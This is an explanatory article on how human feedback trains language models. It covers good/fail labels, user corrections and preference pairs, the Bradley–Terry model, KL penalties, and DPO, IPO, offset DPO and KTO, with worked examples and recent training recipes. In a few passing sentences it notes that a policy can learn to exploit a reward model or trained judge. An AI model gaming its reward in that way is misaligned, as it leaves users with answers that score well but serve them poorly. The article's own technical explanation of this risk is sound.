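# Good/Fail Labels, Corrections and Pairwise Preferences: How Structured Human Feedback Trains Language Models

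## What feedback can people give on an AI answer, and what does training do with it?

A large language model is a program that computes which text is likely to follow a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train a model on a very large body of web pages, books and code, then train it further to answer questions usefully. Part of this further training uses human feedback, meaning people's judgements of the model's answers.

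A user enters a prompt, and the model returns a response. A person can give the response a good/fail label, which is a yes-or-no mark such as thumbs up or thumbs down. They can also write a correction by editing or rewriting the response, and the developer stores it with the original. They can also compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which produces a preference pair made up of a chosen response and a rejected one.

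Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils in Denver. Denver is about 1,600 metres above sea level, and water boils there at about 95 °C. The model gives two answers. Answer A is "In Denver, water boils at 100 °C." Answer B is "About 95 °C, because air pressure is lower at Denver's altitude." The user could mark A fail, mark B good, choose B over A, or change "100" in A to "95". All four give the developer some reason to prefer the right number, but the developer learns something different from each.

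### How training changes the answers

A model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. So the same prompt can get answer A one time and answer B another. Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

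In the notation of the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. It equals the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. For a long response that product is minuscule, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

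Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is all the tokens before it. A probability is at most one, so a log-probability is at most zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely response.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the opening "In Denver, water boils at". It then assigns 0.6 to "100" and 0.2 to "95", and after either number it assigns 0.9 to the ending "°C." Answer A has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.054, and its log-probability (using natural logarithms) is −2.92. The same sentence with "95" has probability 0.018 and log-probability −4.02. The wrong sentence is three times as likely as the right one, entirely because of the one token where they differ.

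Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers from which it computes these probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example responses and adjust the parameters so that the log-probability of each example rises. If they train on the sentence with "95", and the probability of that token rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the log-probability of the sentence rises from −4.02 to −3.10. The probability of "100" must then fall from 0.6, but only because the probabilities at each step sum to one. The procedure does not identify "100" as the mistake. Methods that use fail marks or rejected responses directly lower the log-probability of a particular response. In either case, the same parameters produce every other answer, so an adjustment made for Denver may also change the model's answers about La Paz or sea level.

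Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to produce a good answer, but people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They then fitted a reward model (a second network that scores behaviour) to the choices, and trained the policy by trial and error to score higher. With 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's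 GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked sets of four to nine responses, which the team used to train a reward model. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, credits this method with powering ChatGPT. Developers have since added more stages, including training on problems whose answers software can check.

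### The penalty for drift

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that training pushes hard enough toward high scores can end up producing text that scores well and serves nobody. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from it. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

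$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average change in a response's log-probability from the reference model to the policy, with each response weighted by how often the policy gives it. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus beta times the divergence, where beta is a number the developer sets. A large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model.

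A toy example shows how much this matters. The only possible responses are the sentence with "100" and the sentence with "95", and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as before. A policy that swaps these probabilities has a divergence of 0.55 from the reference model. Suppose "95" earns a reward of 1 and "100" a reward of 0. With beta at 1, the best trade-off between reward and divergence gives "95" a probability of only 0.48, so the policy still gives the wrong answer slightly more often than the right one. With beta at 0.1, the probability of "95" rises above 0.999. A strong penalty does harm here because the reward is correct, but it would have limited the damage if the user had rewarded "100" by mistake.

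Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), keeps beta and the reference model but trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

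### What each record holds

Training software expects feedback in a fixed layout. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers an open-source library for training language models, has one format with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and another with a prompt, a single response and a true-or-false label. For corrections, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, use a record of the context, the model's response and the user's edited version. The Denver feedback would come out like this:

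| What the user does | Form of the record | Contents, after the Denver question |
|---|---|---|
| Marks A fail | (prompt, response, mark) | "In Denver, water boils at 100 °C."; fail |
| Marks B good | (prompt, response, mark) | "About 95 °C, because air pressure is lower at Denver's altitude."; good |
| Corrects A | (prompt, original, corrected text) | "In Denver, water boils at 100 °C."; "In Denver, water boils at 95 °C." |
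| Chooses B over A | (prompt, chosen, rejected) | "About 95 °C, because air pressure is lower at Denver's altitude."; "In Denver, water boils at 100 °C." |

A developer learns from the fail mark on A that this user found the response unacceptable, but not why. The number may be wrong, or the user may have wanted Fahrenheit. The mark also doesn't supply a better answer, so training that only makes A less likely could raise the probability of "90" as easily as "95". The good mark on B supplies a response worth repeating, though the developer can't tell whether the user checked the number or just liked the explanation.

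Labels do have the advantage that people judge each response on its own. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls such feedback absolute, as opposed to relative feedback such as preferences and corrections. Two bad answers can both get a fail, whereas a forced choice between them would hide that both are bad. Labels are also more abundant than preferences and faster to collect, according to *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) to train on them without pairs. But most users don't have to rate the answers they get. Metz and colleagues suggest that a volunteered label points to a very positive or very negative reaction, and that developers might read silence as agreement. In the Denver case, silence could just as well come from a user who believed answer A.

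When a user chooses B over A, training can push the model toward responses like B and away from responses like A. But B differs from A in having the right number, the word "about" and an explanation, and the developer can't tell from one pair which of these the user cared about. If the chosen responses include explanations often enough, training may make the model explain more without making it more accurate. The choice also doesn't show whether either response is good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often only the better of those shown, and every candidate may be wrong. The user might still have chosen B if it had put the boiling point at 97 °C. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Some interfaces let users rate how much better one response is, and an early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the team still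 reduced the ratings to a binary signal to train its reward model.

If users mark one answer to a prompt as fail and another as good, a developer can combine the two marks into a preference pair. Converting a preference pair into good and fail marks requires an extra assumption, because a user may think even the preferred answer is poor.

The correction locates the problem most precisely. The original and edited texts differ only in the number, so the developer can see what the user objected to and what they wanted instead. Misra and colleagues point out that one such record supports three kinds of training. The edited text can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning, the edited and original texts can form a preference pair, and the policy can be trained to reduce the amount of editing, which here is one replaced token if the model treats each number as a single token. They count a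 response that the user leaves unchanged as an "empty edit", with zero editing. That is reasonable when users read carefully, but a user who never noticed the error in A would leave the same record as one who found nothing to correct.

A corrected response may not be the best one, either. Misra and colleagues allow for users who improve a response only partly, as the Denver user did by fixing the number without mentioning altitude. A harder problem arises when a correction relies on information the model didn't have. Suppose the prompt had been "At what temperature does water boil here?", with no mention of Denver. The user's change from "100" to "95" would still be right, but a model trained on that record could start giving 95 °C to people at sea level. Such edits are common in at least one product. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied records from 30,000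 medical encounters in which clinicians revised notes drafted by an AI tool. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's inputs did not support, such as a fact from an unrecorded conversation.

The value of any of these records also depends on which model wrote the response. On-policy data is feedback on responses written by the model in training, or by a very recent version of it. In reinforcement learning the term strictly means the exact current version, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely. If another model wrote answer A, and the model in training would almost never produce it, lowering its probability further does little for the answers users see. A correction is a mixed case because the model wrote the original and a person wrote the replacement, whereas both responses in an ordinary preference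 pair usually come from a model. To sort feedback this way, a developer needs to know which model wrote each response, and none of the record forms in the table includes that information.

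## How does a choice between two answers train a model?

When a user picks answer B over answer A, the developer learns which one won but not how close it was. To train on such choices, the developer needs an assumption that links them to the quality of the answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

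$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Chess players' Elo ratings work in much the same way. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score on its own doesn't show whether a response is good.

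*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) describes this model in an equivalent way. A person perceives each response's score with some random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. The error allows for people who choose differently on different days, but no set of scores can reproduce a pattern in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. And if half of the users want Celsius and half want Fahrenheit, the best-fitting scores for the two versions of an answer are equal, just as they would be if nobody cared about the units.

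### Fitting a reward model

Suppose ten users compare the Denver answers and eight choose B. Maximum likelihood means picking the scores that make these choices most probable. If d is B's lead over A, the probability of the ten choices is σ(d)⁸ × (1 − σ(d))², which is highest when σ(d) is 0.8, so d is 1.39. In practice, people minimize the negative logarithm of this probability, called the loss. It is 6.93 when d is 0, 5.00 when d is 1.39, and 6.49 when d is 3. The loss is nearly as high at 3 as at 0 because a lead of 3 makes the two choices of A very improbable.

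Preference datasets often have just one choice for each pair of responses, and a developer needs scores for responses that nobody has compared. So they train a neural network to output the score. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common design, which is a language model after supervised fine-tuning, with an extra layer that produces a single number. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is an average over all pairs in the dataset:

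$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

This is the same calculation as for the ten users, except that it fits one network to every choice at once. If people keep choosing answers that include an explanation, the network can give a high score to an explanation that was not in its training data.

In the older approach, the developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy against the reward model, with the KL penalty. The standard algorithm for years was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It works, but the developer has to run several large models at once and generate new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues describe the process as complex and often unstable.

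### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same goal of high reward with a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution, which mathematicians knew long before DPO. The best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

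$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

This is because the goal, rewritten in terms of π*, equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the goal is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

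The earlier toy example had only two responses, "100" and "95", with reference probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and rewards of 0 and 1. With beta at 1, the rescaled values are 0.75 × e⁰ = 0.75 and 0.25 × e¹ = 0.68 before normalization. Their sum is Z = 1.43, so the probability of "95" is 0.68 / 1.43 = 0.48.

With a real language model nobody can compute Z. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of just 20 tokens. The trick in DPO is to solve the equation for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

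$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z remains, but it depends only on the prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for any two responses to it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. In the toy example, the first term is 0.64 for "95" and −0.36 for "100". Each is below the true reward by log Z, which is 0.36, so the difference between them is still exactly 1.

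That first term is the implicit reward, with the policy in training standing in for π*:

$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y^{+}) - \hat{r}(x, y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

For each pair, the developer needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The policy doesn't have to generate any text during training.

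Rafailov and colleagues prove that, even with this shortcut, DPO can under mild conditions represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, which affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that DPO and reinforcement learning share the same optimum even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the best-fitting scores are finite. But with a limited dataset and a training run that stops early, the two methods can produce quite different models.

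### The Denver pair in numbers

Suppose beta is 0.1 and some training has raised B's log-probability by 3.0 over the reference model and lowered A's by 2.0. B is now about 20 times as likely as it was, and A about a seventh as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 for B and 0.1 × (−2.0) = −0.2 for A. The difference between them, the margin, is 0.5. The modelled probability that a user prefers B is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474. At the start of training the policy was identical to the reference model, so the margin was 0, the modelled preference 0.5 and the loss 0.693.

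The gradient describes how the loss changes as the parameters change, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For one pair with margin m, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\; \sigma(-m)\; \Big[\nabla \log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^{-} \mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the step, raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's. The factor σ(−m) is the probability the model currently gives to the choice the user did not make, so a pair has more effect when the model favors the rejected response. Beta multiplies the whole step. The table shows how σ(−m) changes, with beta fixed at 0.1. Its second column is the rise in B's log-probability over the reference minus the rise in A's.

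| Margin | B's rise minus A's rise | Modelled preference for B | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −10 | 0.27 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4.0 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raises one log-probability and lowers the other without the weight, and found that the model could degenerate.

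The table also shows why a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. With beta at 1, the same shifts of 3.0 and −2.0 would give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, so this pair would have almost no further effect on training. With beta at 0.1, the policy has to move ten times as far to reach the same margin.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it would also be 0.474 if B's had fallen by 1.0 and A's by 6.0. DPO can therefore make the chosen response less likely, and this does happen when developers train on stored responses. A modelled preference of 0.62 also doesn't mean that the policy now gives B more often than A, because the implicit reward measures how far each response's log-probability has moved from where it began. In the earlier example, A began at −2.92. If the longer answer B began at −12.0, training has moved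 A to −4.92 and B to −9.0, and the model is still about 59 times as likely to write A.

### When every choice looks certain

The weight in the table gets small but never reaches zero. If the data contain only votes for B over A, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the best margin is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that an infinite difference in reward outweighs the penalty at any finite beta. The optimal policy therefore gives A a probability of zero, however strongly the developer meant to keep the policy close to the reference model.

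This can happen even when people disagree. Suppose 80% of users would prefer B. If three of them vote, all three choose B about half the time, and the data then look as if everyone agrees. With one vote per pair, the data always look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a reward model is less prone to this problem, because a reward network in practice never outputs infinite scores, and developers regularise it to keep its scores moderate. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. Many developers also stop training early to limit the problem.

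The same researchers proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). Instead of a Bradley–Terry score, the quantity to maximize is the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, again minus a KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so no response can earn an infinite reward. From this they derive a squared loss on each pair. If h is the chosen response's rise in log-probability over the reference minus the rejected response's rise, and τ is the strength of the penalty (the part beta plays in DPO), then

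$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right]$$

When τ is 0.1, the target for h is 5, and the Denver pair is already there (3.0 + 2.0). IPO would therefore make no further change for this pair, and would bring h back down if it rose to 8. DPO would still raise h from 5, with a weight of 0.38.

When the reference model gives two responses equally often and users always prefer the first, the best IPO policy gives the first a probability of 0.993 with τ at 0.1, 0.62 with τ at 1 and 0.51 with τ at 10. The best DPO policy gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases. The team also trained small policies with three possible responses for 18,000 steps, using one recorded choice for each pair, and these choices put the responses in a clear order. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength tested, while IPO stayed near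 the reference when the penalty was strong. These toy problems establish the mechanism, but the paper has no experiments on language models, so it doesn't show how much the mechanism hurts a real training run.

IPO has its own weakness, because its target is the same for every pair, regardless of the log-probabilities the reference model gives the two responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability more than 1/(2τ) above that of the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the rejected response higher. This happens with the Denver pair if B starts at −12.0. A then starts 9.08 ahead, the target is 5, and A is still 4.08 ahead after perfect training.

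IPO, by contrast, doesn't need people's preferences to fit a single set of scores. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), which extends IPO, researchers have shown that minimizing the IPO loss on freshly collected pairs amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. This equilibrium is roughly a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and it can exist even when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

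### Ties and graded choices

An interface can also let users say how much better one answer is, or that the two are about the same. On a five-point scale, a user might choose between "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". An eight-point scale like the one in the early Anthropic project has no middle point, so a user who sees no difference still has to favor one answer. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 used four grades, which Amini and colleagues list as significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure.

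DPO needs one chosen and one rejected response, so a developer who uses it unmodified discards the grades. Someone who thinks B is much better and someone who thinks it is barely better produce identical records, each with a starting loss of 0.693 and the same effect on the policy. Careless or marginal choices therefore have as much influence as strong ones. A pair where only one response tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine counts as much as a pair where the responses differ by a comma.

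Ties are harder to use because there is no winner to record. A tie still shows that this user doesn't care about the differences between the two responses, though many developers would drop it. A developer can keep that information by counting the tie as half a vote for each response. The loss for that pair is then lowest at a margin of 0, where it is 0.693. At the Denver margin of 0.5, the loss would be 0.724, and training would push the margin back toward 0. Choosing each tie's winner by coin flip would have the same effect on average, with more noise.

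The half-vote idea extends to other fractions. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes using a reward model to estimate the probability that one response beats the other, then using that estimate to weight both sides of the DPO loss. The loss is lowest at a margin of 0.20 when the estimate is 55%, and at a margin of 2.94 when it is 95%. Because these margins are finite, fractional votes also remove the incentive to keep widening the margin without limit, a problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified.

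Human grades shouldn't be converted in the same way, with "slightly better" as 65%, say, and "much better" as 95%, because how strongly people prefer an answer is different from how likely they are to prefer it. Nearly everyone might prefer a version of an answer without a typo but call it only slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model would turn that near-unanimity into a large difference in score. In a dispute over politics, users might split evenly while every one of them ticks "much better".

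DPO with an offset, the method of Amini and colleagues, uses strength more directly. They subtract an offset Δ from the margin before computing the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y^{+}) - \hat{r}(x, y^{-}) - \Delta\big)\Big]$$

With an offset of 1, the Denver pair at its margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.974 and a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.474 and 0.38 without it. A pair continues to have a strong effect on training until its margin is well past the offset. In the paper's main experiments, the offset is the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores. On a seven-point quality scale, a one-point difference gives an offset of 0, which is ordinary DPO, and a six-point difference gives 1.79.

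Their clearest results come from tasks where a classifier supplied the scores. When they trained a model to produce less toxic text using 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely helped, while the version with an offset cut toxicity by almost half. The gap was smaller with 10,000 pairs. The test that used human grades provides weaker evidence. The team trained a six-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries that people had rated from one to seven, then had GPT-4 compare the two methods' summaries on 100 test posts. At five settings of randomness, the offset version won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of the time. With only 100 posts, 62% is the only result clearly better than chance. These results give some reason to think that grades help, especially when data are scarce, but the summary experiment alone wouldn't justify making a rating form much longer.

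The offset also doesn't change training on the weakest preferences. A pair with an offset of 0 still has no finite best margin, so ordinary DPO's tendency to overstate a marginal choice remains. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC-HF). By contrast, its ranking loss drops to zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by a fixed amount, although that amount is the same for every pair.

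### The first experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using GPT-2, with a classifier serving as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned the most reward at every distance from the reference model, even when compared with PPO that had access to the true reward.

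The next task was to summarize Reddit posts, using human preferences from an earlier project. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. When people compared the two methods, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The third task used Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues with human preference labels. DPO did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method that is far too slow for everyday use.

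The summary results are close, and the human judges who compared DPO with PPO agreed with each other only 65% of the time. But DPO reached similar quality with far simpler code and almost no tuning, which made preference training practical for groups that couldn't manage reinforcement learning.

### Where developers use DPO now

Several openly documented training recipes still use DPO, but in those that describe their labels, most come from AI. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was already trained with AI labels. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), its developers collected responses from 20 outside models and from OLMo 2 itself, and had GPT-4o score them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. They reduced these scores to a binary choice by averaging the four for each response, taking the highest-scoring response as chosen and picking one of the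 others at random as rejected.

Its successor, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), is the best-documented case. The developers used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both for the version that reasons at length before it answers and for the one that answers directly. For the reasoning version, they used 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote every chosen response, and a model from the same family with 0.6 billion parameters wrote every rejected one. The developers assumed that the larger model's response was better, and no human or AI judged the individual pairs.

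They did this because continuing supervised fine-tuning, in which their model learned to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses, made it worse. Training on the same kind of responses paired with poor ones made it better. They argue that the contrast between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

In one comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning and 72.7 after DPO. It averaged 71.9 with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps could be partly luck. But on each benchmark the developers tracked during reinforcement learning, the model trained with DPO first ended up level with or ahead of the one trained without it.

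For the version that answers directly, the team added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, and greater contrast between the responses again improved the results. They first updated the OLMo 2 procedure with better models to write the responses and a better judge, but the average score was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data. They suspected that all of the responses were now too good to differ much. Including responses from weak models in every set raised the score to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the large-model, small-model pairs gave 60.4.

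This could matter to a platform that collects choices from the public, because a model may learn little from comparing two answers by equally strong models, but the Olmo experiments don't test that. Someone choosing between two good answers may care about a difference in tone or honesty that an average over mathematics and coding benchmarks wouldn't measure.

The Olmo team ran into two other problems that would also apply to human pairs. One was that in a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, and a model trained on such pairs becomes wordy. The team removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the model with shorter answers did better after reinforcement learning.

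More data can also hurt. On two benchmarks, one for chat and one for logic puzzles, scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. The developers cite Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues on this point and tune the size of the dataset. The drop in scores fits the theory, since a rule that always prefers the larger model's answer produces labels with no disagreement.

Other recent recipes place preference training elsewhere or replace it:

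- *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss open model, describes DPO after reinforcement learning, followed by a final stage that aligns the model with a written charter.
- The developers of EngGPT2, in *EngGPT2* (2026), use a DPO-style stage straight after supervised fine-tuning. Training on two responses at a time roughly doubles the memory that each example needs, so they halved the maximum length of text from 32,000 tokens to 16,000.
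- The Phoenix-VL developers have the current policy write new pairs during training, which a reward model then scores.
- In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers use no preference stage after supervised fine-tuning. Software can check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, and they didn't want errors in a reward model to interfere.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the last approach as common for reasoning and for agents that carry out tasks. When software can verify an answer, developers often skip preference training, because a model can learn to exploit a trained judge. They use preferences for questions that software can't check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful.

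Even there, developers don't always choose DPO or new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with an openly available reward model for open-ended questions, so that the feedback applies to the model's own answers. The developers collected no new human judgements. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogues on which Rafailov and colleagues had trained DPO in 2023, but didn't use its human preference labels for training.

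## How can a model learn from good/fail labels without pairs?

DPO can't use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response because its reward includes a term, β log Z(x), that can't be computed in practice and cancels only when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

Z(x) roughly reflects how easy the prompt is. Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1, a bad one earns 0, and β is 1. If the reference model answers a prompt well 90% of the time, β log Z(x) is 0.93, and a good answer has an implicit reward of just 0.07 under the best policy. If it answers well only 10% of the time, β log Z(x) is 0.16 and the good answer's implicit reward is 0.84. A thumbs-up on a hard prompt should therefore move the policy much further than one on an easy prompt, but the label doesn't record how hard the prompt was.

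### Keeping the good answers, or finding pairs

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the responses marked good. It needs no reference model, but it makes no use of the responses marked fail. The good responses also come disproportionately from easy prompts and generous users, so the model mostly trains on what it already does well.

A variant called conditional fine-tuning keeps the failures in the training data and marks each response as "good" or "bad". When the model is in use, the developer supplies the "good" marker. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared this method with DPO on Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

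When a prompt has both a good and a failed response, the developer can train on the two as a pair with DPO, and the difficulty of the prompt cancels out. But Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, point out that most data from user logs doesn't come in pairs. Even if a platform collected two labelled responses to every prompt, many of the labels would match. If a model answers well 90% of the time, and the labels are accurate and independent, only 18% of prompts would have one good and one failed response. Pairing also discards the prompts where both responses failed, which may be where the model most needs to improve.

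Ideally, both labels in a pair come from the same person. Suppose a lenient user marks answer A good without checking its temperature, which is wrong, and a strict user fails answer B because it doesn't give Fahrenheit. Pairing the two makes A the chosen response, so DPO would train the model toward the wrong temperature.

### A classifier as the reward model

A developer can also train a classifier to predict the label. If s(x, y) is the classifier's score and ℓ is 1 for good and 0 for fail, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

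$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell \log \sigma\big(s(x, y)\big) + (1 - \ell) \log \sigma\big({-s(x, y)}\big)\Big]$$

Here σ(s) is the predicted chance of a good mark. If that chance is 0.9 for B and 0.2 for A, their scores are 2.20 and −1.39. The developer can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, as Meta did with a classifier that predicted users' Love reactions, or generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. The classifier can also score new responses from the current policy, so the developer can train on responses nobody has labelled. But the policy can learn to exploit the classifier, as it can any reward model.

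This approach has worked well where answers are plainly right or wrong. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, note that researchers have trained such classifiers for mathematics and code and used them as reward models. Judging open-ended answers one at a time is harder. In their tests, AI judges gave most responses high scores. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in only 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as agreement raised that to 92.6%. People who can only choose good or fail will produce ties too, but a classifier trained on many labels can learn finer differences, such as when 95% of users accept one kind of answer and 80% accept another.

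### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

KTO trains the policy on the labels directly, without a classifier. Its name and its basic shape come from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between uncertain outcomes. In their account, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point. Each additional dollar matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. With the median values from their experiments with monetary gambles, the felt value of an outcome z is

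$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

where z₀ is the reference point. A gain of $100 has a felt value of 57.5, and a loss of $100 has one of −129.5.

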